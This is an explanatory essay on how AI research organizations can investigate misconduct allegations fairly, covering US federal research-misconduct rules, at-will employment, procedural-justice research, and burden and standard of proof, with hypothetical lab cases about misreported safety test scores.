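# Fair procedures for investigating misconduct allegations within AI research organizations

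## Misconduct allegations in AI research organizations and how they are handled

A misconduct allegation is a claim that a particular person has broken a rule of their workplace, their profession or the law. AI research organizations receive such claims, as other employers do. Some of these organizations are companies that build and sell AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are nonprofits, many with only a few dozen staff, that study the dangers of AI or test other people's models. In either case, somebody has to investigate and decide how to respond, often while the accuser and the accused still work in the same office.

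American universities and hospitals have handled allegations of dishonest research under federal rules for more than thirty years. AI companies mostly fall outside those rules and rely on employment contracts, their own policies and the judgment of managers and directors.

### Four kinds of allegation

The narrowest kind of misconduct is research misconduct, which means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. American health research uses definitions from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately.

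If a researcher tests a model that reads chest scans, deletes 200 scans that the model got wrong, and reports that it found 94 percent of the tumors, that would be falsification. If he made up the figure without running the test, it would be fabrication. If a faulty script dropped the scans and he failed to notice, it would probably be neither, because honest error does not count as research misconduct. Differences of opinion and authorship disputes between former collaborators do not count either.

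Mistreatment of people covers harassment, bullying and discrimination. For example, a junior engineer declines a team lead's dinner invitation, and a week later he takes her off the project her promotion depends on. The evidence may consist only of two people's memories of a private conversation and whatever the calendar and message history show about the timing.

In a confidentiality case, an engineer might email slides describing an unreleased model to a friend at a rival company. Server records will usually show who sent what to whom. People more often dispute whether the material was secret and whether the sender had reason to think the recipient was allowed to see it.

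The last kind is breach of a safety commitment made in public. Suppose a company has promised outside testers four weeks with every new model before release, but a vice president cuts this to four days to meet a launch date and tells the board that testing is complete. Everyone may agree on the dates but disagree about what the promise meant, and the accused may be the person who would normally order an investigation.

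A single dispute can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on who describes it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were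 not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no more specific reason.

The company accuses the researchers of misconduct involving confidential information, while the researchers' account is closer to a dispute about safety commitments in which the company is the accused. The public statements do not establish which account is right, because they identify neither the material nor the policy clause at issue.

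### The people in a case

The accuser reports suspected misconduct by the accused. Research-misconduct rules call them the complainant and the respondent. Witnesses describe what they saw or provide records they hold. An investigator, who may be one manager, a committee or an outside law firm, collects the evidence and works out what it supports. A deciding official then makes the final determination and chooses the consequences.

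Once an accuser reports alleged misconduct, the institution takes over the case and has to prove it, whereas in a lawsuit the plaintiff would have to. The federal rule does not require the institution to tell the accuser whether an investigation will follow.

The same rule bars the research integrity officer, who administers the procedure, from also serving as the deciding official. Small organizations often lack this separation. In a nonprofit of thirty people, the head of operations may take the complaint, interview everyone and draft the conclusion for an executive director who hired both the accuser and the accused.

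### The federal procedure for research misconduct

The rule, Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 93), governs research supported by the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a unit of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees it. HHS revised the rule in 2024, the first major revision in nearly twenty years according to *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* (2024), a Bloomberg Law commentary co-written by a former ORI director. The revised rule applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after January 1, 2026. In March, ORI (2026) issued guidance on confidentiality, interviews and old cases, and set April 30 as the date for institutions to submit their updated policies.

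Suppose the researcher with the chest scans was working on an NIH grant. The research integrity officer, or another official the institution names, would first assess his colleague's report. Using only readily available information, the official decides whether the alleged conduct would be research misconduct as the rule defines it, whether the work falls within the rule's scope, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to identify possible evidence. "His numbers always look too good" would probably fail this assessment, but "He removed 200 scans from the March test set; compare these two files" would probably pass. If all three conditions are met, the institution must open an inquiry. If not, the official must keep notes detailed enough for ORI to check the reasoning later. The official must act promptly, but the rule sets no deadline in days.

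Next the institution secures the records, whenever possible before or at the same time as it notifies the accused, so that nobody can tamper with them. It inventories the evidence and stores it securely. Copies are acceptable if they are substantially as good as the originals, which matters when the originals are on shared equipment. In an AI laboratory, the evidence would include evaluation logs, the code's version history and raw model outputs. The institution must keep all of it for seven years after the case ends.

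The inquiry is preliminary fact-finding to decide only whether a full investigation is justified. An investigation is justified if there is a reasonable basis for thinking that the allegation describes research misconduct within the rule's scope, and some preliminary sign that it may have substance. The integrity officer can conduct the inquiry, with help from experts, or the institution can convene a committee. Interviews are optional. Nobody may make a finding of misconduct at this stage, however strong the evidence. The institution writes a report, the accused may comment on it, and the inquiry should take no more than 90 days. If it takes longer, the report must explain why.

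If the case proceeds to an investigation, the institution has 30 days to begin it and 180 days to complete it. Both main stages now have longer time limits. Cal Poly Humboldt, a public university in California, compared its old and new policies and listed increases from 60 to 90 days for the inquiry and from 120 to 180 days for the investigation. The investigators must now examine all the relevant evidence and interview the accused, the accuser and any other available person reasonably identified as having relevant information. They record and transcribe each interview. They must also follow up significant leads. For example, if the March test set is missing 200 scans, they have to check the April and May test sets too.

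The accused sees a draft of the report and has 30 days to answer it. The final version addresses each allegation separately and states whether the committee recommends a finding of misconduct. A finding requires the institution to prove that the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. HHS defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Bloomberg Law describes a common situation in which this definition will be hard to apply: a junior researcher falsifies something and a senior co-author, who provided little training or supervision, never notices. The commentary leaves institutions to determine, under their own policies, whether the senior person was indifferent to a known risk or merely inattentive.

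The deciding official then issues a written decision on whether misconduct occurred, who committed it and what the institution will do. Each institution decides whether the accused can appeal internally. HHS proposed a 120-day limit for these appeals but dropped it after commenters objected that appeals were an internal matter for institutions. If the accused appeals, the institution must promptly notify ORI, which waits for the result.

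In the last stage, ORI staff read the institution's record and judge whether the proceedings were timely, fair and thorough enough to support the conclusions. They can return the case for corrections, close it, settle it or make their own finding. HHS can then require a correction or retraction, place the researcher's grants under supervision, or try to recover the grant money. A researcher who contests ORI's finding has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, who reviews the written record. If ORI makes no finding, the institution's decision still stands.

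The process can take about ten months (90 days, then up to 30, then 180), not counting any extension, appeal or federal review. HHS estimated that the paperwork takes 221,030 hours a year across 230 institutions, or roughly 960 hours each, including 160 for writing the investigation report. Bloomberg Law observes that most people who go through the process are not found responsible.

### Why the rule rarely binds AI companies

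The rule applies to institutions that apply for or receive Public Health Service support for biomedical or behavioral research, whereas the leading AI companies get most of their money from investment and sales. Companies can still be covered, because the definition of an institution expressly includes industrial laboratories and even independent researchers. An AI company that took an NIH grant for the chest-scan model would have to follow the rule for that research, and even an unsuccessful application would bring the proposed work within its scope. The rule would not cover the company's privately funded chatbot research.

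Even where the rule applies, it covers only the first of the four kinds of allegation. HHS leaves institutions free to handle other misconduct as they see fit. An AI company could voluntarily adopt the same stages for all four kinds, but no federal office would check its work.

Employment law fills part of the gap. In the United States, the default is employment "at will", which either side can end at any time and for almost any reason. According to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*, this applies in every state except Montana. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) allows either party to end a job with no fixed term at will, on notice to the other. In most other countries, an employer must have cause to dismiss someone, according to *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, a reference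 page from Justia. Two employees of the same company who are accused of the same act may therefore have quite different protection if they work in different countries.

An employer may not fire someone for a reason the law forbids, such as race, disability, or having reported illegal or unsafe practices. Staff with a signed contract or a union agreement may have further protection, and courts in many states have set other limits, for instance where the employer's own conduct created an implied contract. Outside those limits, a company can dismiss an accused employee as soon as it receives a complaint, without investigating.

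Many employers investigate anyway, partly because they fear litigation. The California Chamber of Commerce advises in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that relying on at-will status alone gives an employer little protection against claims of wrongful termination, discrimination, harassment or retaliation. An investigation gives the company a documented reason for firing someone. This gives employers an incentive to build a file that will hold up in court, but such a file can fall well short of a fair account of what happened.

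Internal policies come next. These include the code of conduct, the confidentiality rules and the published safety framework. The organization writes these policies and usually interprets them itself. OpenAI's statement about the three researchers relied on such policies, and the public cannot compare the researchers' conduct with the policies' wording.

The board of directors sits above the policies. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes before making recommendations to the full board. The company would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security." Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first members. The committee's task was to review processes, not to judge individual cases.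 Still, an allegation that a chief executive had broken a safety commitment would have to go to much the same people, who would have the same freedom to decide what to publish.

### Secrecy, equity and small circles

At-will employment is common to most American workplaces. Several other features make AI organizations harder than most.

One obstacle to investigating misconduct in AI research organizations is secrecy, for which there are often good reasons. A model's design is valuable to competitors, and details of a security flaw can help an attacker. But secrecy also makes it harder for an outside investigator to see the evidence and for a witness to describe it. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns outside their companies,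 according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories were parties to the dispute. A company would answer that it cannot let each employee decide which secrets to keep, but an investigator has to work under the agreements whichever side is right.

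Equity raises the stakes of misconduct decisions. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in installments over several years. If an engineer with $2 million in shares vesting evenly over four years is fired after one year, she keeps $500,000 and ordinarily loses the rest. A misconduct finding could therefore cost her $1.5 million as well as her job. A colleague thinking of giving evidence against a powerful manager can calculate what he would lose if he were fired too. Even vested shares have sometimes looked insecure. In May 2024, OpenAI faced a backlash over exit documents that tied departing employees' vested equity to signing an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. CEO Sam Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that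 the company was fixing the documents.

The small size of the field, especially in AI safety, also creates conflicts of interest. People in AI safety have often studied together, lived together or worked for each other, and many of their organizations depend on the same few funders. An investigator may have written papers with the accused, or a board member may sit on the committee that pays the accuser's salary. HHS recognizes a version of this problem in its category of "small institution," which covers institutions that may be too small to investigate an allegation without actual or apparent conflicts of interest. With ORI's approval, such an institution can file a short statement instead of a full set of procedures. It then reports every allegation to ORI, and federal staff help it work out a process. An AI safety nonprofit with eight employees and no Public Health Service money may have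 the same conflicts, but it has no equivalent office to help it.

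## What makes a procedure fair

An organization outside the federal rule can investigate however it likes, so it needs a way to tell a fair procedure from an unfair one. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1970s, first with courts in mind and later in workplaces. Their term for the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the decision itself, is procedural justice.

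Suppose an AI lab tests each new model for skill at breaking into computer networks. Its safety policy forbids releasing any model that succeeds at more than 20 percent of the tasks. An engineer complains that her team lead ran the test twelve times on the newest model, got scores from 14 to 31 percent, and reported only the 14. He says a bug in the scoring software counted failures as successes in the other eleven runs. The complaint goes to the head of research, who has promised the model to customers in three weeks.

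### Five different objections

If the lab fires the team lead, he could object in at least five ways. He might say that dismissal is too harsh because a colleague got only a warning for the same thing last year, which is an objection about distributive justice, the fairness of outcomes. He might also say that nobody asked for his side before deciding, which is an objection about procedural justice.

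If the head of research called him a fraud in front of his team, his objection concerns interpersonal justice, which is whether the people in charge treat others with politeness, dignity and respect. If the dismissal letter gave no reasons, it concerns informational justice, which depends on honest and adequate explanations. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies and found that people distinguish these four kinds of justice, but not sharply. The correlation between the fairness of outcomes and the fairness of procedures was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone who dislikes the result will often think worse of the process too.

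Finally, the team lead might say that the finding is false because the software really was faulty. None of the four kinds of justice determines whether a finding is true. The head of research could reach the right answer by tossing a coin, and a careful committee could hear everyone, explain its decision politely and still be wrong because somebody had edited a log.

### Control over the process and control over the decision

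The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this line of research. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun's 2005 review of the field, describes how they sorted procedures by what the people in a dispute control. Process control is influence over which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Decision control is direct influence over the result.

| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the decision |
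| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial hearing | The parties | A third party, such as a judge |
| Inquisitorial investigation | The third party | The third party |

Thibaut and Walker described imaginary conflicts to American students, without labels such as "lawyer" and "judge", and asked which procedure was fairest. A strong majority chose the adversarial one. Later researchers got the same result in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial. People in Asian countries, however, tended to split their support between adversarial hearings and mediation. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will give up control over a decision as long as they can present their case, which researchers now call the voice effect.

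Most misconduct investigations belong in the bottom row of the table. Under the federal procedure, investigators choose the witnesses and ask the questions, while the accused answers and comments on drafts. That leaves the accused little control of either kind. But MacCoun notes that people rate inquisitorial procedures more favorably when they get a chance to speak, so an investigator can give the accused a voice without turning the case into a trial.

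Leaving the investigator in control of the evidence can also reduce bias in the facts that reach the decision-maker. Thibaut and Walker ran experiments in which they knew all the available facts and could check how many reached the decision-maker. The facts presented were more biased when each side had a representative than when a neutral person assembled them. In a 1980 experiment that MacCoun also describes, adversarial questioning biased witnesses' answers toward the side that had called them. The adversarial procedure, which the students thought fairest, was therefore worse in this respect at conveying the facts.

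Thibaut and Walker later proposed using inquisitorial procedures for disputes about truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that the two can be separated in practice. In the engineer's complaint, whether the scoring software was faulty is a question of truth, but she and the team lead have their careers at stake, and the head of research has a launch at stake.

### Leventhal's six rules

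In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the idea of procedural justice from courts to organizations. He thought it required more than a chance to speak, and listed six rules a procedure should follow for people to see it as fair. *Breaking the silence*, a study of mistreatment at work, uses his list and notes that doubts about procedural justice often arise over how employers investigate complaints.

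His rule of consistency requires the same procedure for different people and at different times. If the lab cut off a junior researcher's access to test records the day a colleague accused her last spring, it should also cut off the accused team lead's access, even though the launch depends on his team. Consistency is not enough on its own, since a lab could be consistent by refusing everyone a hearing.

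Bias suppression means that the person deciding should have no stake in the result. The head of research has a large stake. If he finds against the team lead, the model may be over the 20 percent limit and the launch will be delayed. If he clears the team lead, the score of 14 stands and the model can launch on time. Somebody with no part in the launch should decide, though an outsider the lab pays may feel some of the same pressure.

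The accuracy rule requires the lab to collect good information and use it. That means retrieving all twelve runs, with the raw model outputs and the version history of the scoring software, and asking an engineer from another team to rescore them. If the fault affected only nine of the eleven discarded runs, the team lead still has to explain the other two high scores.

Even a careful investigator sometimes gets it wrong, so Leventhal also asked for correctability, a way to fix bad decisions. Suppose the lab finds against the team lead, and a month later a programmer discovers that the fault had affected all eleven runs after all. Somebody must have the power to reopen the case, on appeal or otherwise, and give him his job back.

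Representation is the closest of the six to Thibaut and Walker's idea of voice. It requires the decision-maker to consider the views of the groups the decision affects. Besides the engineer and the team lead, these include the two colleagues who signed the test report with him and the security staff who rely on its scores. A co-signer may know why the team threw out the other runs.

Ethicality requires the procedure to respect ordinary moral standards. An investigator would break this rule by promising the engineer anonymity he cannot guarantee in order to get the full set of runs, or by searching the team lead's messages to his doctor for signs of stress, even if the evidence turned out to be accurate.

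The rules can conflict. Telling the team lead about the complaint early helps him prepare his answer, but it gives him time to delete runs. The federal rule on securing records early addresses this conflict.

Leventhal's longer list seems to capture something that voice alone misses. Colquitt and colleagues tested how well each idea predicts people's ratings of a procedure's fairness. Process control explained 26 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding Leventhal's rules raised this to 47 percent, and adding respect and explanation raised it to 53 percent.

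The researchers then reran the test, this time starting with the fairness of the outcome, which explained 33 percent by itself. Everything else together added 24 points, nearly all of them from Leventhal's rules and respectful treatment. Process control added almost nothing of its own, partly because people who have a say also tend to report that a procedure met the other rules. Still, a lab that gives the team lead a long interview but lets the head of research decide and never rescores the runs has probably put its effort in the wrong place.

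### What people do when they think a procedure is fair

The 2001 review also covered how employees feel and behave. In *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) repeated the review with 493 independent samples. As a rough guide to both reviews' results, researchers call a correlation of 0.1 weak, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong.

| Correlation of procedural justice with | Colquitt and colleagues, 2001 | Colquitt and colleagues, 2013 |
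| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.52 | 0.56 in the supervisor, 0.54 in the organization |
| Commitment to the organization | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Voluntary behavior that helps the organization | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Job performance | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Theft, retaliation and similar conduct | −0.27 | −0.23 |

Most of the results held up well, although the link with job performance shrank by about a third. People who think their employer's procedures are fair trust the employer a good deal more and behave somewhat better. The last figure in the table comes from 30 samples with 6,455 people. Squaring it shows that the two measures share about 5 percent of their variation. Many of these studies also surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that an employee who steals calls the company unfair to excuse the theft.

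In a 2006 study of American scientists, Brian Martinson and colleagues found that those who believed their institutions treated them unfairly were more likely to admit to research misbehavior. *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a much smaller survey at public universities in eastern Uganda, found that the odds of misconduct were 4.5 times as high among respondents who reported what they saw as unreasonable promotion decisions. But the survey had only 70 respondents, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 15. Surveys like these also leave the direction of cause uncertain, because a department may deny promotion to a researcher who cuts corners, and the researcher may then resent the decision.

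In the study closest to a misconduct case, Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues surveyed 996 workers who had been fired or laid off, as MacCoun reports. The best predictor of who filed a wrongful termination claim was how workers felt their employer had treated them during the termination, ahead of how much money they expected to win and how they had been treated over their whole time at the firm. Interviews four months later suggested that the feeling of bad treatment came before the claim. The researchers estimated that an employer could save $13,200 per termination if the departing worker saw the treatment as honest and respectful.

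Procedure also seems to matter most to the people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 studies and found that fair procedures had their largest effect on people's reactions when the outcome was bad. The team lead will probably care more about how the lab investigated him if it fires him than if it clears him.

People who already hold strong beliefs about a case are harder to win over with a fair procedure. In one experiment that MacCoun describes, participants who received independent evidence that a defendant was innocent judged a conviction unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. An engineer who has seen all twelve scores herself may react the same way to a finding that clears her team lead.

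### Hollow hearings

Nearly all of this research measures whether people think a procedure is fair. Colquitt and colleagues say explicitly that their field counts an act as just if most people perceive it that way. This definition is sensible for studying morale but is a weaker guide to designing an investigation, which also has to find out what happened. These studies typically examine pay raises, appraisals, hiring decisions and layoffs, in which there may be no hidden fact to discover. In the engineer's case, by contrast, investigators have to find out whether the scoring software had the fault.

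An experiment published in 1990 by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley shows how far perception can differ from reality. As MacCoun describes it, students took part in a simulated job in which an experimenter set their workload, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group had no chance to comment. The experimenter told the second group that a demanding schedule was tentative, listened to their opinions, and then announced a schedule closer to what they wanted. He told the third group that the demanding schedule was final but that he welcomed their comments, then heard them out and calmly repeated his decision.

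The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, unsurprisingly, since they also got an easier schedule. But the students who spoke after it still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. They even felt that they had more control, though the experimenter had told them they had none. Lind and his colleagues concluded that being heard makes a decision seem fairer "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision." They expected the effect to be at least as common in real life, where a manager can hide that nobody is listening.

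MacCoun gives the example of an injury case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement. The plaintiff's lawyer feared that the plaintiff would turn it down because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge dressed for a trial and let her testify from the witness stand, with the public seats empty. She then accepted the settlement. Her testimony could not have affected the terms, because the lawyers had already agreed on them.

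The head of research could do much the same. He could invite the team lead to a quiet room, take notes for an hour, thank him for his candor, and send a dismissal letter he had drafted the day before. The team lead might well leave thinking he had received a fair hearing, even though nobody had looked at the scoring software. The $13,200 estimate gives an employer a reason to care about that impression whether or not the finding is right.

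Accusers can be treated the same way. MacCoun draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1952 described how con artists calm a victim after taking his money, a practice known as "cooling the mark out." One method is to offer the victim a new status to replace the one he has lost. Goffman saw ordinary organizations do the same when they promoted an awkward colleague to a courtesy title to get him out of the way. A lab could make the engineer "senior adviser on testing" and praise her courage, but still release the model on schedule.

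Secrecy probably makes this easier. Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos have argued that people rely on the fairness of a procedure when they cannot judge the outcome directly. Most of the lab's staff will never see the twelve runs, and confidentiality rules may keep them from learning the finding. They can see only whether the process looked orderly, which is the easiest part to stage.

An accurate procedure can also look unfair. An investigator who spends two weeks recovering deleted files, says little and asks blunt questions may learn exactly what happened and still get poor ratings for fairness from everyone she interviewed.

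A real hearing can still help establish the truth. The team lead knows things the investigator does not, including which version of the scoring software he used and whom he told about the fault. If he can give this information before anyone decides, and somebody checks it, the finding is more likely to be right. The checking improves accuracy, and the fairness ratings do not measure it.

### Whether sham procedures backfire

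Defenders of procedural justice can reply that a sham hearing works only until somebody notices. Staff at a small lab talk to each other, and the same managers will handle the next complaint. Once people learn that the decision letter was ready before the interview, they may trust the managers less than if there had been no interview. On this view, an employer has to be fair to keep the benefits of seeming fair.

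Some evidence suggests that a hearing does little good, and may do harm, when it cannot change the outcome. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that people who have a say come to expect the result they want, so such a hearing could leave them more disappointed. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers, found that a say in budgeting affected their sense of fairness by giving them a feeling of control. It did not confirm that they valued speaking for its own sake. Workers like these would probably lose interest in hearings once they learned that the hearings changed nothing. Laboratory studies by van den Bos and colleagues also found that having a voice affects people less when they already know whether an authority is trustworthy. A manager known for holding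 sham interviews would presumably gain little from another.

The experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley doesn't fit this reply well, though. The students who commented too late knew from the start that the decision was final, so there was no deception for them to discover, and they still gave higher ratings than the group that stayed silent. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) also fits badly with the idea that only influence counts. In two studies, researchers randomly promised participants different amounts of influence over the grading of a written assignment. The more people appreciated having a say, the fairer they thought the process was.

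The evidence that sham procedures backfire is therefore thin and mostly indirect, concerning expectations, budgets and reputations. None of these studies followed employees who had believed in an investigation and later learned that it was a sham. The evidence on the other side is also limited, because a student in a brief simulation has no job to lose and no colleagues to compare notes with the next day. Sham procedures seem likely to backfire in a lab where people know each other well, but only if someone finds out. A manager who controls the records may reasonably expect that nobody will, so an organization that wants accurate findings cannot rely on the fear of exposure to produce them.

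A lab also can't rely on asking people afterward whether they felt heard. MacCoun suggests instead studying how the authorities choose their procedures and whether anything people say in a hearing affects the result. A lab could do this with its own cases. It could keep the draft finding from before the accused replied, compare it with the final version, and have a second investigator reexamine some closed files without seeing the first conclusion. If twenty accused employees in a row have replied and no draft has changed, the drafts may have been accurate, or the investigators may not be reading the replies. The second investigator's results would help the lab tell which explanation is right.

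## Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone makes a finding. If an organization does not decide both before any case begins, a second investigator who reexamines a closed file may believe the same witnesses as the first but disagree with the finding because one of them wants stronger proof.

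### Who loses when the evidence runs out

A team lead might report only the lowest of twelve test scores and blame a bug for the higher ones. If the lab's storage system has already erased the raw outputs, nobody can rescore the runs to find out whether the high scores were real or caused by a bug. The lab must then clear him if it has the burden of proof, but find against him on the same evidence if he has it.

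Employers and universities usually choose between preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence, which is stricter. The stricter standard has no official numerical threshold, but *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) cites a survey in which federal judges put it at about 75 percent on average. In surveys, judges put the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, at around 90 percent.

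Under the preponderance standard, who bears the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Under a 75 percent standard, it matters much more. If the lab must be 75 percent sure of guilt, it clears an employee it thinks is 60 percent likely to be guilty. If the employee must instead make the lab 75 percent sure of their innocence, the lab finds against them whenever it thinks guilt is more than 25 percent likely. An employer could therefore promise to use "clear and convincing evidence" and still be very harsh if the accused has to supply that evidence.

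Lawyers also separate the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker. The lab could require the team lead to name the software version he thinks was faulty, without requiring him to prove that the fault caused the scores. Sometimes the accused side carries part of the burden. In retaliation claims it can shift back and forth between the two sides, and in English defamation law the person who made a statement has to prove it true.

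### What the federal rule requires

Under section 93.103 of the federal research-misconduct rule, a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, and proof of the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence.

HHS defines acting intentionally as acting "with the aim of carrying out the act," and acting knowingly as acting with awareness of it. Neither definition mentions a wish to deceive. A researcher who deletes 200 scans because he thinks the scanner was broken has acted knowingly, so his case would depend on whether the deletion misrepresented the research and departed from accepted practice. Several commenters asked for clearer lines between the three mental states, but HHS kept its definitions of "intentionally" and "knowingly," saying that extra terms could introduce ambiguity.

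"Accepted practices" include the professional norms of researchers and institutions that seek and receive Public Health Service awards. An AI company that adopted the rule would need to define accepted practices by other means, such as its own written policy on how staff run and report tests.

Section 93.105 places the burden of proof on the institution or HHS. The accused has to prove any affirmative defense, which is a reason not to hold him responsible even if the allegation is true. For example, he might show that the university had already examined the same allegation and cleared him. He must also prove any mitigating facts that bear on the penalty. The standard for both is again a preponderance of the evidence.

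If the institution proves that the accused intentionally or knowingly destroyed the relevant research records after learning of the allegation, the destruction counts as evidence of misconduct. The accused's refusal to hand over records they claim to have also counts as evidence of misconduct.

According to a comparison by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2024), the previous version, from 2005, also covered researchers who had the chance to keep records and did not, if they were at least reckless and had departed significantly from accepted practice. Under that wording, a researcher who let a server delete his logs could have created evidence against himself before anyone accused him. The current text no longer lists this situation, although HHS says that institutions may still draw such inferences from other facts where appropriate.

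### Is honest error a defense?

The rule excludes honest error from research misconduct but leaves unclear who must prove it. One reading treats honest error as an affirmative defense, which the accused must prove. On the other reading, honest error means only that intent, knowledge and recklessness were absent, so the institution must prove that one of them was present.

Suppose a script dropped 200 scans from a test set, and the researcher says he never noticed. The committee thinks there is a 45 percent chance that he knew, a 45 percent chance of honest error, and a 10 percent chance that somebody else changed the script. If he has to prove honest error as a defense, he loses, because he has not shown that it is more likely than not. If the institution has to prove that he knew, he wins for the same reason.

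The text supports the second reading better. Section 93.103 includes the mental state among the requirements for a finding. Under section 93.105, decision-makers must consider credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether the institution has met its burden, which would be odd if the burden were on the accused. But that sentence directly follows the one about affirmative defenses, in the same paragraph, so the confusion is understandable. HHS had proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith," according to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary of the final rule. It dropped the definition after most commenters on the point called it unnecessary.

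The accused should probably have to produce some evidence of a mistake, and the institution should have to persuade the decision-maker that it was not an honest one. People can rarely prove that they failed to notice something, but they can usually say which script they ran and when they last checked it. A mistake can still be reckless, for example if the researcher knew that the script had dropped scans twice before and ran it again without checking.

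### Deriving a threshold

Setting a standard of proof means trading one kind of mistake against another. Let *a* be the harm from a finding against an innocent person and *b* the harm from clearing a guilty one. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the allegation is true.

If the lab finds against the accused, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it clears him, the expected cost is *pb*. It should make the finding when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, which rearranges to:

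*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a wrongful finding and a wrongful clearance are equally bad, the probability threshold for finding misconduct is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If a wrongful finding is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrongful finding is nineteen times as bad.

High stakes for the accused do not by themselves justify requiring stronger proof in serious cases, though people often argue that they do. As Kaplow also points out, high stakes make wrongful clearances worse too. If a researcher faked the results of a safety test, clearing him could leave a dangerous model in use and leave him in charge of the next test. If both harms double, the formula gives the same threshold. Anyone arguing for a stricter standard has to show that the harm to the innocent rises faster than the harm from letting the guilty continue.

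### One accuser, two accusers

A threshold is useful only if somebody can estimate *p*, the probability that the allegation is true. Bayes' rule provides a way to do this. It starts with a prior, the probability before considering a piece of evidence, and adjusts it according to how much more likely that evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false.

Suppose a junior engineer says that her manager took her off a project because she declined his dinner invitation. The investigator starts with a probability of 0.30 that the allegation is true. She then finds that the manager made the change an hour after the refusal and recorded no reason. The investigator judges this evidence four times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false.

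In a hypothetical 1,000 cases like this one, 300 managers are guilty and 700 are innocent. If 80 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent leave such a record, 240 guilty managers and 140 innocent ones will have left one. The probability that a manager who left such a record is guilty is therefore 240 out of 380, or 0.63. The same result follows from multiplying the initial odds of guilt, 0.30/0.70 or 0.43, by 4 (80 percent divided by 20 percent), which gives odds of 1.71 to 1, or a probability of 0.63.

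Then a second engineer describes similar treatment by the same manager. If she has never discussed it with the first engineer, the investigator might think her account three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds rise to 5.14 and the probability to 0.84. But if the two women compared notes before either reported him, the second account is weaker evidence, because hearing her friend's story might have shaped how she described events. If her account is only 1.2 times as likely if he is guilty, the probability is 0.67.

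The case meets a 75 percent standard at 0.84 but not at 0.67, so the investigator should find out early whether the accusers had talked, when, and what each had written down beforehand. A diary entry or a text to a sister from before the conversation could restore most of the second account's weight. The investigator should not treat the conversation as a sign of lying. Colleagues in a forty-person office talk to each other, and many people would ask a friend whether it had happened to her too before accusing their boss.

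Accounts can rely on the same source even if the accusers have never met. If two engineers suspect a colleague of faking results because of the same faulty dashboard, their suspicions are one piece of evidence. Similarly, five accusers who all heard a rumor from one person add little to what that person knows.

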